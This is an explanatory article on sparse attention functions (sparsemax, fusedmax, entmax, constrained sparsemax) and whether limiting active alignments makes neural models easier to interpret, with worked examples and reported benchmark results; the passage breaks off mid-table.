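# Limiting the number of active alignments in neural attention to make models easier to interpret

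## What an active alignment is and why fewer might be easier to read

Attention is a component of neural networks that links pieces of input to one another and gives each link a number, its weight. The pieces may be sentences, words, or tokens (the words and word fragments that language models split text into). Each link is called an alignment, and it is active if its weight is above zero. In dense attention, the standard design, every alignment is active. Sparse attention sets many weights to exactly zero. Since 2016, researchers have built several kinds of sparse attention, hoping that a person who wants to know how a model reached its output will have only a few alignments to read.

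Much of this work began with fairly small models that classify or translate text. It now matters more widely because attention is a core part of the transformer, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that attention in transformers is usually diffuse, with every token linked to every other, and that this makes it hard to interpret and audit.

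### How attention works on a pair of sentences

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio used attention to translate English into French in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014). Earlier translation networks encoded the whole source sentence as one fixed-length vector (a list of numbers), and their output got much worse as sentences grew longer. The new network kept one vector for each source word. Before producing each French word, it computed new weights and used them to average those vectors. Bahdanau and colleagues called these weights a soft alignment because they spread the match for one French word over several English words.

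*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) put the operation into the form that transformers use. Suppose a model has to decide whether "The dog sleeps" implies "An animal is resting". The model holds a vector for each word. It multiplies each vector from the second sentence by a learned matrix to get a query, and each vector from the first sentence by two other learned matrices to get a key and a value. The names recall a database search, in which a query that matches a key retrieves the value stored under it.

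Now take the word "animal". The network compares its query with the key of each word in the first sentence by taking their dot product, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. This gives one score per word. A transformer also divides each score by the square root of the number of entries in the key, because very large values would hamper training. The standard next step is softmax, which raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so that the weights are positive and sum to one. With invented scores of 1, 3 and 0, the arithmetic is as follows.

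| Word in the first sentence | Score | e to the power of the score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1 | 2.72 | 0.114 |
| dog | 3 | 20.09 | 0.844 |
| sleeps | 0 | 1.00 | 0.042 |

The last step is to add 0.114 times the value of "The", 0.844 times the value of "dog", and 0.042 times the value of "sleeps". The network passes this weighted sum, a vector, to its later layers.

It does the same for "An", "is" and "resting". Three words on one side and four on the other make 12 possible alignments, and in general two texts with n and m pieces have n × m. Softmax makes all of them active, because e raised to any finite power is greater than zero. Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) point out in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* that a softmax weight can be zero only if the score is minus infinity. Designers sometimes set scores to minus infinity by hand, as Vaswani and colleagues did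 to stop a model that generates text from drawing on words it has not yet produced. Every other pair still gets some weight.

In practice a computer also produces weights so small that they amount to rounding error. Swanson, Yu and Lei (2020), in *Rationalizing Text Matching*, therefore counted an alignment as active only if its weight exceeded 0.01 divided by n × m. That threshold would be about 0.0008 for the 12 alignments above, so the 0.042 on "sleeps" would count as active.

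A reader can easily follow twelve alignments, but the number grows quickly. Swanson and colleagues matched news articles sentence by sentence, and their standard attention model had an average of 637 active alignments per pair of articles. Transformers have far more, because a text usually attends to itself and each layer runs several attention heads in parallel, each with its own matrices and weights. An alignment between two token positions inside one head is called an attention edge. In a language model that links each token only to itself and to earlier tokens, a text of 64 tokens has 2,080 edges per head. The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 heads, so a short paragraph of 64 tokens has about 300,000 edges.

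### The argument for fewer

Swanson and colleagues argue for sparse attention on the grounds that fewer active alignments leave a person less to examine. They want each piece of one text to align with only one or a few pieces of the other, and the total to be small enough for a person to go through. Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, appeal to Occam's razor and to an older statistical practice of fitting a model with a penalty that drives many of its coefficients to exactly zero, so the analyst reads only the rest.

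Keeping only the few largest weights in dense attention also gives a short list, but that list can leave out large contributions to the model's weighted sum. Each contribution is the weight times the value vector, so a small weight can still produce a large one. If the value vector of "sleeps" in the example had length 50 and that of "dog" had length 2, "sleeps" would contribute a vector of length 2.1 and "dog" one of length 1.7. Leaving out "sleeps" because it has the smallest weight would then remove the largest contribution. A weight of exactly zero removes the pair from that weighted sum whatever its value vector holds. One reason Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) give in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* for switching attention edges off entirely is that small non-zero weights still let information through.

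There is some direct evidence that the small weights affect the model's answers. Swanson and colleagues trained a dense attention model on e-SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs like the one above in which people have highlighted the words that justify the right answer. The model was right 82.1% of the time with all its weights, and 76.3% of the time after they deleted the alignments below a cutoff. Someone who read only the larger weights would therefore have missed something the model was using.

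A zero attention weight removes a pair from only one weighted sum in one head. The same word may still affect the output through another head, another layer or another word's vector, which limits the argument that fewer active alignments make a model easier to read.

### Limits that serve speed

Many models restrict attention to reduce computation rather than to make the model easier to interpret. The number of pairs grows with the square of the text's length, so dense attention needs a lot of computation on long inputs. Vaswani and colleagues suggested letting each position attend only to a neighbourhood of r positions, which cuts the number of pairs from n × n to n × r. For a text of 10,000 tokens and a neighbourhood of 100, that is one million pairs per head instead of 100 million.

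A million pairs are no more readable than 100 million. If the designer fixes the pattern in advance, the remaining pairs reflect the designer's budget rather than what is useful to the model for the task. Top-k attention uses the model's own scores instead, keeping the k highest-scoring keys for each query. Draye and colleagues still consider it a poor tool for making a trained model readable. A small k removes pairs that the model needs, while a large k leaves too many to read. Every query also keeps the same number of keys, whether it needs none or several.

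Methods that aim at readability reduce the number of active alignments as far as the model's performance allows, but they may not save any computing time. For example, Draye and colleagues train a layer that computes a score for every pair before discarding most of them. Knowing that a model is described as "sparse" is therefore little help in judging whether anyone could read its attention.

### Two doubts

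The more obvious worry is that limiting alignments might make the model less accurate. Bahdanau and colleagues presented soft alignment as an advantage, using the example of translating "the man" as "l'homme". A strict word-for-word alignment would match "the" with "l'" and "man" with "homme". But "the" can be "le", "la", "les" or "l'" in French, depending on the noun that follows, so the model has to draw on both English words to get the article right. Sparse attention can keep both alignments active, but a tight enough limit would force the model to drop one.

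Early results differ on whether having fewer active alignments lowers accuracy. Swanson and colleagues found that replacing softmax with sparsemax, which can return exact zeros, lowered accuracy on e-SNLI from 82.1% to 75.0%. Treviso and Martins used a different network on the same underlying sentence pairs and got 78.8% with sparsemax and 78.3% with softmax. The effect on accuracy seems to depend a good deal on the rest of the model.

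The other doubt is whether an alignment to a word picks out information about that word alone. A network has usually mixed information between words before it computes attention, so the vector at "dog" is a contextual representation that may also hold information about "sleeps". Bahdanau and colleagues designed their network so that each source vector carries information about the whole sentence, with a focus on the nearby words. A single active alignment to "dog" might then bring in information from the entire sentence. In *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that justify their predictions with excerpts, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) suggest that this mixing is a likely reason why attention weights so often fail as explanations. If they are right, reducing the number of active alignments makes attention easier to read without making it a more accurate explanation.

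### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that people tend to conflate when they use the word "interpretable". Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An alignment between "dog" and "animal" is highly plausible because any English speaker can see why it should matter, but it would be just as plausible if the model had actually based its prediction on sentence length.

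They illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case. They argue that asking people whether an explanation looks good cannot establish that it is faithful, because people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation.

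This matters for sparse attention because a short list of sensible-looking pairs makes a very plausible explanation. Treviso and Martins argue that such a list is also more likely to be faithful, because the mechanism that selects the words takes part in the decision. DeYoung and colleagues call explanations faithful by construction when the model cuts an excerpt out of the text and passes only that excerpt to the classifier. That holds only if the discarded text cannot affect the classifier in some other way, and attention over contextual representations does not meet this condition. Jacovi and Goldberg advise testing the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" like any other claim. They also expect no method to pass perfectly, and ask for degrees of faithfulness instead of a yes-or-no judgment.

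### What researchers measure

Faithfulness can't be measured directly. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers have to use proxies that make different assumptions, and the results can change with the task and the model. Several of these proxies concern a rationale, the part of the input offered as the reason for a prediction. In *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods*, Saha, Majumdar and Mitra (2022) say that a person should be able to understand a rationale readily, and that the model should make the same prediction from it as from the full input. Work on sparse attention has used six measures.

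- The number of active alignments, or their share of all possible ones, measures how much there is to read.
- Sufficiency is whether the model still predicts correctly when it receives only the rationale.
- Overlap with human highlights compares the words in the rationale with the words that people marked as evidence. It is a measure of plausibility.
- A reader's success at predicting the model's output is the share of cases in which someone who sees only the explanation can tell what the model answered. The reader may be a person or a simple program.
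- Agreement with feature importance is the correlation between attention weights and separate scores for how much each input affects the output. Those scores come from gradients (how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in the input) or from deleting one word at a time.
- Circuit size is the number of components, such as attention heads or the edges between them, that suffice to reproduce a given behaviour. Draye and colleagues count how many they need to account for 90% of a model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, who set most of a model's parameters to zero instead of its attention weights, use the number of edges as their main measure of interpretability.

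Researchers disagree about what some of these tests show. Treviso and Martins treat a reader's success as a criterion of plausibility. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) treats success on a similar test as evidence of faithfulness. In that study, the explanations that language models wrote for their own answers improved other models' predictions of their behaviour by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about a related test, in which people use explanations to judge whether a model is right, gives some reason for caution. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would soon get better at judging when to trust the model, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model decided.

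Meister and colleagues acknowledge that feature importance scores are themselves estimates, so a mismatch between the scores and attention does not prove that the error lies in attention.

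## Sparsemax on pairs of sentences

In *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, Martins and Astudillo (2016) introduced sparsemax, a replacement for softmax that can return exact zeros, and tried it on sentence pairs like the one about the sleeping dog. Until then, people who wanted zeros commonly ran softmax and then deleted every weight below a cutoff. Sparsemax produces the zeros itself, so the network trains with the same kind of zeros that a reader sees afterwards.

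### The nearest point on the simplex

The probability simplex is the set of all possible lists of attention weights, which are non-negative and sum to one. For two words it is the line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1). For three words it is a triangle with corners at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

Scores can be any numbers, so a list of three scores usually lies somewhere off the triangle. Sparsemax returns the point of the triangle nearest to it in ordinary straight-line distance. If z stands for the scores and p for the weights, then:

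sparsemax(z) = the p in the simplex that makes ‖p − z‖² smallest

The zeros come from the shape of the simplex. The nearest point to the scores is often on an edge of the triangle, where one weight is exactly zero, or at a corner, where two are. Softmax always gives a point strictly inside the triangle, so none of its weights is zero.

### Working it out by hand

Finding the nearest point sounds laborious, but Martins and Astudillo use a known shortcut that needs only sorting and subtraction:

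1. Sort the scores from highest to lowest.
2. Find the largest k for which 1 + k × (the kth score) is greater than the sum of the k highest scores.
3. Subtract 1 from the sum of those k scores and divide by k. The result is the threshold.
4. Subtract the threshold from every score, and replace anything negative with zero.

Take three words with scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1. The second step goes as follows.

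| k | 1 + k × (kth score) | Sum of the k highest scores | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | Yes |
| 2 | 2.6 | 1.8 | Yes |
| 3 | 1.3 | 1.9 | No |

So k is 2, and the threshold is (1.8 − 1) / 2 = 0.4. Subtracting it gives weights of 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Softmax would give about 0.45, 0.37 and 0.18, so the third word would still get almost a fifth of the weight.

The test in the second step amounts to adding up how far each higher-scoring word is ahead of a given word. The given word stays active if the total is less than 1. The second word trails the first by 0.2, so it stays active. The third trails the first two by 0.9 and 0.7, a total of 1.6, so it gets no weight. A word that outscores every other by at least 1 therefore gets all the weight. In the dog example, the scores were 1, 3 and 0, so sparsemax would put a weight of 1 on "dog" and 0 on "The" and "sleeps".

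### How many words stay active

Sparsemax can set weights to zero, but it doesn't always do so. With scores of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the third word trails the others by only 0.3 in total, so all three words get nonzero weights. The threshold is (0.9 − 1) / 3, or about −0.033. Subtracting it raises each score slightly, giving weights of 0.433, 0.333 and 0.233. A reader would have as many alignments to look at as with softmax.

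Sparsemax's weights depend on the differences between the scores. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the weights unchanged, but multiplying every score by the same factor can change them, as happens with the same three scores.

| Scores | Weights | Active words |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.433, 0.333, 0.233 | 3 |
| 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 (multiplied by 5) | 0.75, 0.25, 0 | 2 |
| 4.0, 3.0, 2.0 (multiplied by 10) | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |

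Laha, Chemmengath and colleagues (2018), in *On Controllable Sparse Alternatives to Softmax*, objected that sparsemax gives users no explicit control over how many items receive nonzero weight. They added a parameter, λ, and showed that this is equivalent to dividing the scores by 1 − λ before applying sparsemax. Setting λ to 0.8, for example, multiplies the scores by 5. Martins and Astudillo had already done something similar in a separate experiment that used sparsemax to choose several labels for one item. They multiplied the scores by a constant when the model made its predictions, which made the output sparser and improved the results.

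A multiplier like this makes the weights sparser overall, but the number of active alignments still varies from one sentence to the next. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) treats this variation as an advantage. It uses sparsemax in a sparse autoencoder, which redescribes a network's internal vectors as combinations of a few concepts, so that the number of concepts can differ from input to input. People reading the alignments, however, may prefer a guaranteed maximum, which later methods based on optimal transport provide.

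### Why a zeroed word gets no gradient

A network learns by computing gradients, which measure how a tiny change in each internal number would affect its error. Training through sparsemax requires the Jacobian, a table of how a tiny change in each score would affect each attention weight.

Suppose n words are active and the score of one of them rises by a tiny amount d. The threshold is the sum of the active scores, minus 1, divided by n, so it rises by d/n. The word's own weight therefore goes up by d − d/n, and the weight of every other active word goes down by d/n. In Martins and Astudillo's notation, S is the set of active words and |S| is their number:

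change in weight i per unit of score j = δ − 1/|S| if i and j are both in S, and 0 otherwise

Here δ is 1 if i and j are the same word and 0 otherwise. In the first example two words are active, so the responses are ½ and −½. Raising the top score from 1.0 to 1.1 moves the weights from (0.6, 0.4, 0) to (0.65, 0.35, 0).

If the third score rises from 0.1 to 0.2 instead, it is still below the threshold of 0.4. The threshold depends only on the two active scores, so none of the weights change. Under softmax, the third weight would rise from about 0.18 to 0.20. With sparsemax, a small change in the third score doesn't affect the error, so that score's gradient is zero. The word's value vector also gets no gradient from the weighted sum, because the network multiplies it by zero.

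The formula fails only at the exact scores where a word is about to enter or leave the active set, and training can use any of a range of valid substitutes there. *Efficient Marginalization of Discrete and Structured Latent Variables via Sparsity* (2020) notes that small changes in the scores almost always leave the set unchanged.

A word that sparsemax gives zero weight might never become active again. *SSA* (2025) describes a version of this problem in language models that compute attention over a selected subset of earlier tokens. A dropped key gets no gradient, so the model doesn't learn from it at that step. Sparsemax has this problem too, but it is limited because the network scores every word with the same matrices. What the network learns from active words also changes the scores of inactive ones, and a word that gets zero weight in one sentence may be active in the next.

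The zeros also save work in training, because the network can skip inactive words when it passes gradients back through sparsemax. But Martins and Astudillo warned that the sorting seemed poorly suited to graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train most neural networks. *AdaSplash-2* (Gonçalves, Pitorro and colleagues, 2026) largely removed that obstacle for entmax, a family of functions that includes both softmax and sparsemax. It estimates the threshold from a rough histogram of the scores and usually needs only one or two corrections. It trains at least as fast as FlashAttention-2, a highly optimised program for softmax attention, when more than about 60% of the blocks of weights are zero.

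### The entailment experiment

Martins and Astudillo tested sparsemax attention on SNLI, a collection of 570,000 English sentence pairs. People had labelled each pair according to whether the first sentence (the premise) entails the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither.

The network used, with small changes, a design that Rocktäschel, Grefenstette and colleagues had published in *Reasoning about Entailment with Neural Attention* (2015). Two recurrent networks each read a sentence one word at a time and update a vector, called the state, after each word. The first reads the premise. The second starts from the first network's final state and reads the hypothesis. The attention step then compares the final hypothesis state with the state at each premise word to give each premise word a score. Softmax or sparsemax turns these scores into weights, and the classifier receives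 the final hypothesis state and the weighted sum of the premise states.

Each alignment in this design links one premise word to the hypothesis as a whole. A premise of 15 words has 15 alignments however long the hypothesis is, so even the dense version is fairly short.

Martins and Astudillo compared four versions. One had no attention and passed the last premise state straight to the classifier. Another, which they called logistic attention, gave each premise word its own weight between 0 and 1, without requiring the weights to sum to 1.

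| Version | Accuracy on development pairs (%) | Accuracy on test pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No attention | 81.84 | 80.99 |
| Logistic attention | 82.11 | 80.84 |
| Softmax attention | 82.86 | 82.08 |
| Sparsemax attention | 82.52 | 82.20 |

Sparsemax scored 0.12 points higher than softmax on the test set, which is about 12 of its 9,824 pairs, and 0.34 points lower on the development set. Neither gap is large enough to show that one is better. Niculae and Blondel (2017), in *A Regularized Framework for Sparse and Structured Neural Attention*, later trained the same kind of network with the same code and got 81.66% for softmax and 82.39% for sparsemax. The softmax figure differed by 0.42 points between the two papers, more than three times the test-set gap that Martins and Astudillo had found. Sparsemax therefore seems not to have reduced this network's accuracy. That may not hold for other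 designs, since Swanson and colleagues saw a seven-point loss on related data.

The network without attention got 81% of the test pairs right, so attention of either kind added only about one percentage point.

### What the selected words show

Martins and Astudillo printed four pairs and marked the premise words that had non-zero weights. The network had labelled all four correctly.

| Premise, in brief | Hypothesis, in brief | Correct label | Active words |
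|---|---|---|---|
| A boy on a camel talks on his phone | A boy is riding an animal | Entailment | "rides", "on", "camel" |
| A girl in a pink coat plays with a yellow toy golf club | Her jacket is blue | Contradiction | "a", "pink", "coat", "yellow" |
| Two black dogs play on the grass | The dogs are swimming in a lake | Contradiction | "frolicking", "grass", "together" |
| A laughing man sits beside another man, who is clasping his hands | Two mimes sit in silence | Contradiction | "laughs", "seated", "next", "man", "clasping" |

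The lists are short. Only five of the 26 words in the last premise are active. Most of the choices also make sense: a camel is an animal, and a man who laughs isn't silent. Martins and Astudillo concluded that sparsemax gives a more compact and interpretable selection than softmax.

They did not measure interpretability, though. They did not report the average number of active words, compare the selections with human highlights, or ask readers to use them. The evidence is the four examples, which came from Rocktäschel and colleagues, who had hand-picked them from small random samples. Four correctly labelled pairs cannot show how the selections look in general, or on pairs that the network gets wrong.

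One of these four words, "yellow", is the colour of the toy golf club and has no bearing on whether the girl's jacket is blue. Rocktäschel and colleagues had reported that, on the same sentence, their softmax network attended to "pink" but not to "yellow", which they took as a sign that it understood the context. The sparsemax network kept both words, and a reader can't tell whether "yellow" contributed to the answer.

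It is also unclear how much the inactive words contributed. The second recurrent network starts from the last state of the premise, which carries information about every premise word, and its own final state goes directly to the classifier. A word with a weight of zero can therefore still affect the prediction. Rocktäschel and colleagues cautioned against reading too much into the weights because nothing forces their model to rely on attention alone. When two sentences were unrelated, the weights settled on function words such as articles and prepositions, and they suspected that the prediction then depended mostly on the final hypothesis state. The earlier doubt about contextual representations applies to the active words, since the state at "camel" also reflects the words before it.

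A model can also answer correctly when its attention weights point to the wrong place. In *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2022) built artificial tasks in which only one segment of the input determines the label, so they knew where attention should go. In one task with three classes and nine segments, they trained a simple softmax attention model that was 100% accurate but gave the relevant segment the highest score only about 67% of the time. The model had in effect learned to treat one of the three classes as background, and its classifier could still tell the classes apart from the resulting mixture. Training methods designed to encourage sparsity improved this measure. This is better evidence for sparse attention than a handful of examples, although the tasks are much simpler than language.

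### A general recipe

Niculae and Blondel showed that softmax and sparsemax are two cases of one formula. They began with the simplest way to choose among words, which is to put all the weight on the word with the highest score. This maximizes the weighted average of the scores. But it is useless for training, because the weights jump from one word to another when the top two scores cross and otherwise stay the same.

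Their remedy was to subtract a penalty, called a regulariser, that smooths the choice:

weights = the y in the simplex that makes (y · x) − γΩ(y) largest

Here x holds the scores, y · x is the weighted average, Ω is the regulariser and γ sets its strength. If Ω is the negative entropy, the sum of each weight times its logarithm, the answer is softmax. If Ω is half the sum of the squared weights and γ is 1, the answer is sparsemax. The second case holds because ‖y − x‖² equals ‖y‖² − 2(y · x) + ‖x‖², and the last term doesn't depend on y, so the point nearest to the scores also maximises the formula.

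The scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1 show the trade-off. Putting all the weight on the first word gives a weighted average of 1.0 and a penalty of 0.5, for a total of 0.5. An even split gives about 0.63 − 0.17 = 0.47. The sparsemax weights of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 give 0.92 − 0.26 = 0.66, the highest total possible. A smaller γ weakens the penalty and makes the weights sparser. Scaling up the scores has the same effect.

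Researchers can express a preference about the attention weights as a regulariser and derive a new attention function from it. The main difficulty had been computing the gradients, and Niculae and Blondel worked out how to do this for a broad class of regularisers. Entmax, from *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2019), has the same form with a different regulariser. *Learning with Fenchel-Young Losses* (Blondel, Martins and Niculae, 2019) extended the idea to the loss functions used to train models.

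### Fusedmax and contiguous segments

Sparsemax ignores word order. If the words of a sentence changed places but kept their scores, each would keep its weight. The words it selects can therefore be scattered, like "pink" and "yellow" in the example above. Niculae and Blondel thought whole phrases would be easier to interpret.

Their function fusedmax adds a second penalty to the one for sparsemax, equal to a constant, λ, times the sum of the differences in weight between neighbouring words. This penalty tends to give a run of adjacent words the same weight. Fusedmax first pulls neighbouring scores towards each other, making them equal where they are close enough, and then applies sparsemax to the result.

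Here is an example with invented scores and a λ of 0.3.

| Word | Score | Sparsemax weight | Score after the first step | Fusedmax weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| band | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.333 |
| is | 0.4 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.333 |
| playing | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.333 |
| on | 0.0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

Sparsemax drops "is" and leaves two separate words, while fusedmax keeps "band is playing" as a unit. Fusedmax has one more active alignment here, so any gain in readability must come from the three words forming a phrase. Niculae and Blondel used a weaker penalty (λ = 0.1) in their experiments, which preserves more of the differences between neighbouring weights. They also proposed oscarmax, a related method that encourages groups of equal weights anywhere in the sentence.

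On SNLI, fusedmax reached 82.41%, two test pairs better than sparsemax, and oscarmax reached 81.76%. In translation, across several languages and in both directions, every function tested scored within one BLEU point of the best. BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation on a 100-point scale.

Fusedmax had its clearest advantage in summarisation. The network had to write a headline from the first sentence of a news article, and it trained on about four million sentence-headline pairs from the Gigaword news collection. Niculae and Blondel tested it on held-out Gigaword pairs and on DUC 2004, a set of 500 articles with four human summaries each. They scored its output with ROUGE, which measures overlap with the reference summaries. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in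 the same order.

| Test set | Attention | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUC 2004 | Softmax | 27.16 | 9.48 | 24.47 |
| DUC 2004 | Sparsemax | 27.69 | 9.55 | 24.96 |
| DUC 2004 | Fusedmax | 28.42 | 9.96 | 25.55 |
| Gigaword | Softmax | 35.13 | 17.15 | 32.92 |
| Gigaword | Sparsemax | 36.04 | 17.78 | 33.64 |
| Gigaword | Fusedmax | 36.09 | 17.62 | 33.69 |

Fusedmax beat softmax on every measure, by about 0.5 to 1.3 points. On Gigaword, sparsemax alone achieved nearly all of that gain, so fusedmax's preference for contiguous segments added little. The sparsemax gain may not be reliable. Laha and colleagues followed the same set-up a year later and got Gigaword ROUGE-1 scores of 34.80 with softmax and 34.89 with sparsemax, a difference of 0.09, whereas Niculae and Blondel had found 0.91. On DUC 2003, a similar set of articles, their sparsemax model did slightly worse than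 softmax. They did not test fusedmax.

### The claim about readability

Niculae and Blondel state that their functions improve interpretability without a loss in performance. The scores above support the performance claim. Their evidence for interpretability consists of pictures of attention weights, in which fusedmax often picks out phrases such as a noun with its article. Martins and Astudillo gave the same kind of evidence, with fewer examples.

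One of the pictures shows how imprecise judging by eye can be. The premise describes a band playing at a concert while the audience dances, and the hypothesis is "No one is dancing." Niculae and Blondel point out that fusedmax identified the meaningful segment "band is playing". That segment is meaningful, but the hypothesis is false because the audience is dancing.

Martins, Niculae and colleagues (2020) later quantified the comparison for images instead of text in *Sparse and Structured Visual Attention*. They trained networks to answer questions about pictures using softmax, sparsemax or TVmax, a two-dimensional version of fusedmax that favours compact regions of an image. They then compared the attention weights with human attention, recorded by having volunteers sharpen the relevant parts of a blurred picture. The rank correlation was 0.33 for softmax, 0.32 for sparsemax and 0.37 for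 TVmax. Sparsity alone did not bring the weights closer to the human choices, but favouring connected regions helped a little. Like overlap with human highlights, this correlation measures plausibility.

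## Entmax in translation and in transformer heads

Niculae and Blondel's method turns a regulariser into an attention function, but it doesn't specify which regulariser to use. Peters, Niculae and Martins proposed entmax, a family of functions controlled by one number, α, in *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models*. An α of 1 gives softmax, 2 gives sparsemax, and any value above 1 can produce exact zeros. They tested entmax on translation in 2019, and Niculae and Martins soon applied it to transformers with another colleague. These experiments, from 2018 to 2021, used models far smaller than today's.

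### Between softmax and sparsemax

Entropy measures how evenly a set of weights is spread. It is zero when one word has all the weight and highest when every word has the same weight. Entmax looks for weights that favour high-scoring words while keeping some entropy. With z for the scores and p for the weights:

α-entmax(z) = the p in the simplex that makes (p · z) + H(p) largest

H(p) = the sum over all words of (pⱼ − pⱼ^α), divided by α(α − 1)

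H is the Tsallis entropy. Its formula divides by zero at α = 1, but as α approaches 1, H approaches the ordinary (Shannon) entropy, which gives softmax. At α = 2, H is half the difference between 1 and the sum of the squared weights, which gives sparsemax.

Whether attention weights can be exactly zero depends on how fast the entropy rises as a word's weight increases from zero. Shannon entropy rises infinitely fast at that point, so every word gets some weight. For α above 1, the rate is finite, so a low enough score outweighs the gain in entropy and the word gets zero weight.

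The solution has a simple form:

weight of word j = [(α − 1)zⱼ − τ]₊ raised to the power 1/(α − 1)

The brackets with a plus sign mean that negative values become zero, and τ is the threshold that makes the weights sum to one. For α = 1.5, the formula halves the scores, subtracts the threshold, replaces negatives with zero and squares the results. The scores 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1 become 0.5, 0.4 and 0.05. The threshold is −0.227, so the differences are 0.727, 0.627 and 0.277, and squaring them gives weights of about 0.53, 0.39 and 0.08.

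Peters and colleagues found an exact way to compute that threshold. If M is the average of the k highest halved scores, and S is the sum of their squared distances from M, then τ = M − √((1 − S)/k). The right k is the one whose threshold falls between the kth halved score and the next one down. All three words are active here, so k is 3, M is 0.317 and S is 0.112. For most other values of α, a computer can find the threshold by repeatedly halving the range that contains it.

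The third word stays active in this example, but it drops out if all the scores double.

| Function | Weights for scores of 1.0, 0.8, 0.1 | Weights for scores of 2.0, 1.6, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax (α = 1) | 0.45, 0.37, 0.18 | 0.54, 0.37, 0.09 |
| 1.5-entmax | 0.53, 0.39, 0.08 | 0.64, 0.36, 0 |
| Sparsemax (α = 2) | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.7, 0.3, 0 |

A word therefore has to score further below the leading words to get zero weight from 1.5-entmax than from sparsemax. With only two words, the lower-scoring one gets zero weight once the gap between their scores reaches 1 under sparsemax and 2 under 1.5-entmax.

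The two functions also have different gradients during training. Suppose two active words have weights of 0.99 and 0.01, and the second word's score rises by a tiny amount d. Sparsemax raises that word's weight by d/2, as it would if both weights were 0.5. With 1.5-entmax, the increase is about 0.09d for the uneven weights and 0.35d for the equal ones. Peters and colleagues suggested that gradients that depend on the weights in this way may be more informative. A word with a weight of zero still gets no gradient from either function.

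### Translation and word forms

Peters and colleagues used recurrent networks with a single attention mechanism. Such a network normally uses softmax both for attention and in its output layer, where softmax turns a score for each word in the vocabulary into the probability that the word comes next. They replaced softmax with the same function in both places and reported BLEU scores averaged over three training runs.

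| Direction | Softmax | 1.5-entmax | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 25.70 | 26.17 | 24.69 |
| English to German | 21.86 | 22.42 | 20.82 |
| Japanese to English | 20.22 | 20.55 | 18.54 |
| English to Japanese | 25.21 | 26.00 | 23.84 |
| Romanian to English | 29.12 | 30.15 | 29.20 |
| English to Romanian | 28.12 | 28.84 | 28.03 |

The 1.5-entmax model scored highest in all six translation directions, 0.3 to 1.0 points above softmax. Sparsemax lost more than a point in four of them.

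On the German-English validation set, the models had an average of 24.25 active source words for each word they produced with softmax, 5.55 with 1.5-entmax and 3.75 with sparsemax. A 20-word translation would thus have about 485 active alignments with softmax and 111 with 1.5-entmax, which is still a lot to read for one sentence.

The BLEU scores don't isolate the effect of sparse attention because the attention and output functions changed together. When Peters and colleagues varied them separately on German-to-English translation, sparser attention improved validation accuracy very slightly, while the choice of output function mattered much more.

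Their other task, morphological inflection, separates the two more clearly. The network receives a word such as "draw" with the tags "verb, past, participle" and has to spell out "drawn". These are the percentages of forms it got exactly right with about 10,000 training examples for each of 86 languages:

| Output function | Softmax attention | 1.5-entmax attention | Sparsemax attention |
|---|---|---|---|
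| Softmax | 93.15 | 92.32 | 90.98 |
| 1.5-entmax | 94.36 | 94.44 | 94.05 |
| Sparsemax | 94.59 | 94.47 | 94.32 |

In a network with the usual softmax output, sparsemax attention lowered scores by more than two points. The drop nearly disappeared when the output was sparse too. With a tenth as much training data per language, sparse attention did not lower scores with any of the outputs, and it raised them by about 0.6 points with softmax output.

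Peters and colleagues state that entmax attention improves interpretability without reducing accuracy. They measured accuracy thoroughly, and that part of the claim mostly holds as long as the output layer is also sparse. For interpretability, they only counted active words and plotted the attention weights for one sentence, "But we start to see a change." Nobody checked whether the active words were the ones a translator would pick, or whether the network could have translated with those words alone.

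### A cap on each source word

Sparsemax and entmax limit how many source words are active at each step, but not how often the network returns to the same word. Translation networks of the time often repeated themselves or skipped part of the source. In *Sparse and Constrained Attention for Neural Machine Translation*, Malaviya, Ferreira and Martins (2018) addressed this by limiting the total attention each source word could receive over the whole translation. They called this limit the word's fertility, a term from older statistical translation systems.

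Their function, constrained sparsemax, returns the point closest to the scores among those on the simplex that give no word more weight than its remaining credit. Their example has three source words that each start with a credit of 1, and the weights below follow from the words' scores.

| Step | Scores | Sparsemax weights | Credit left before the step | Constrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
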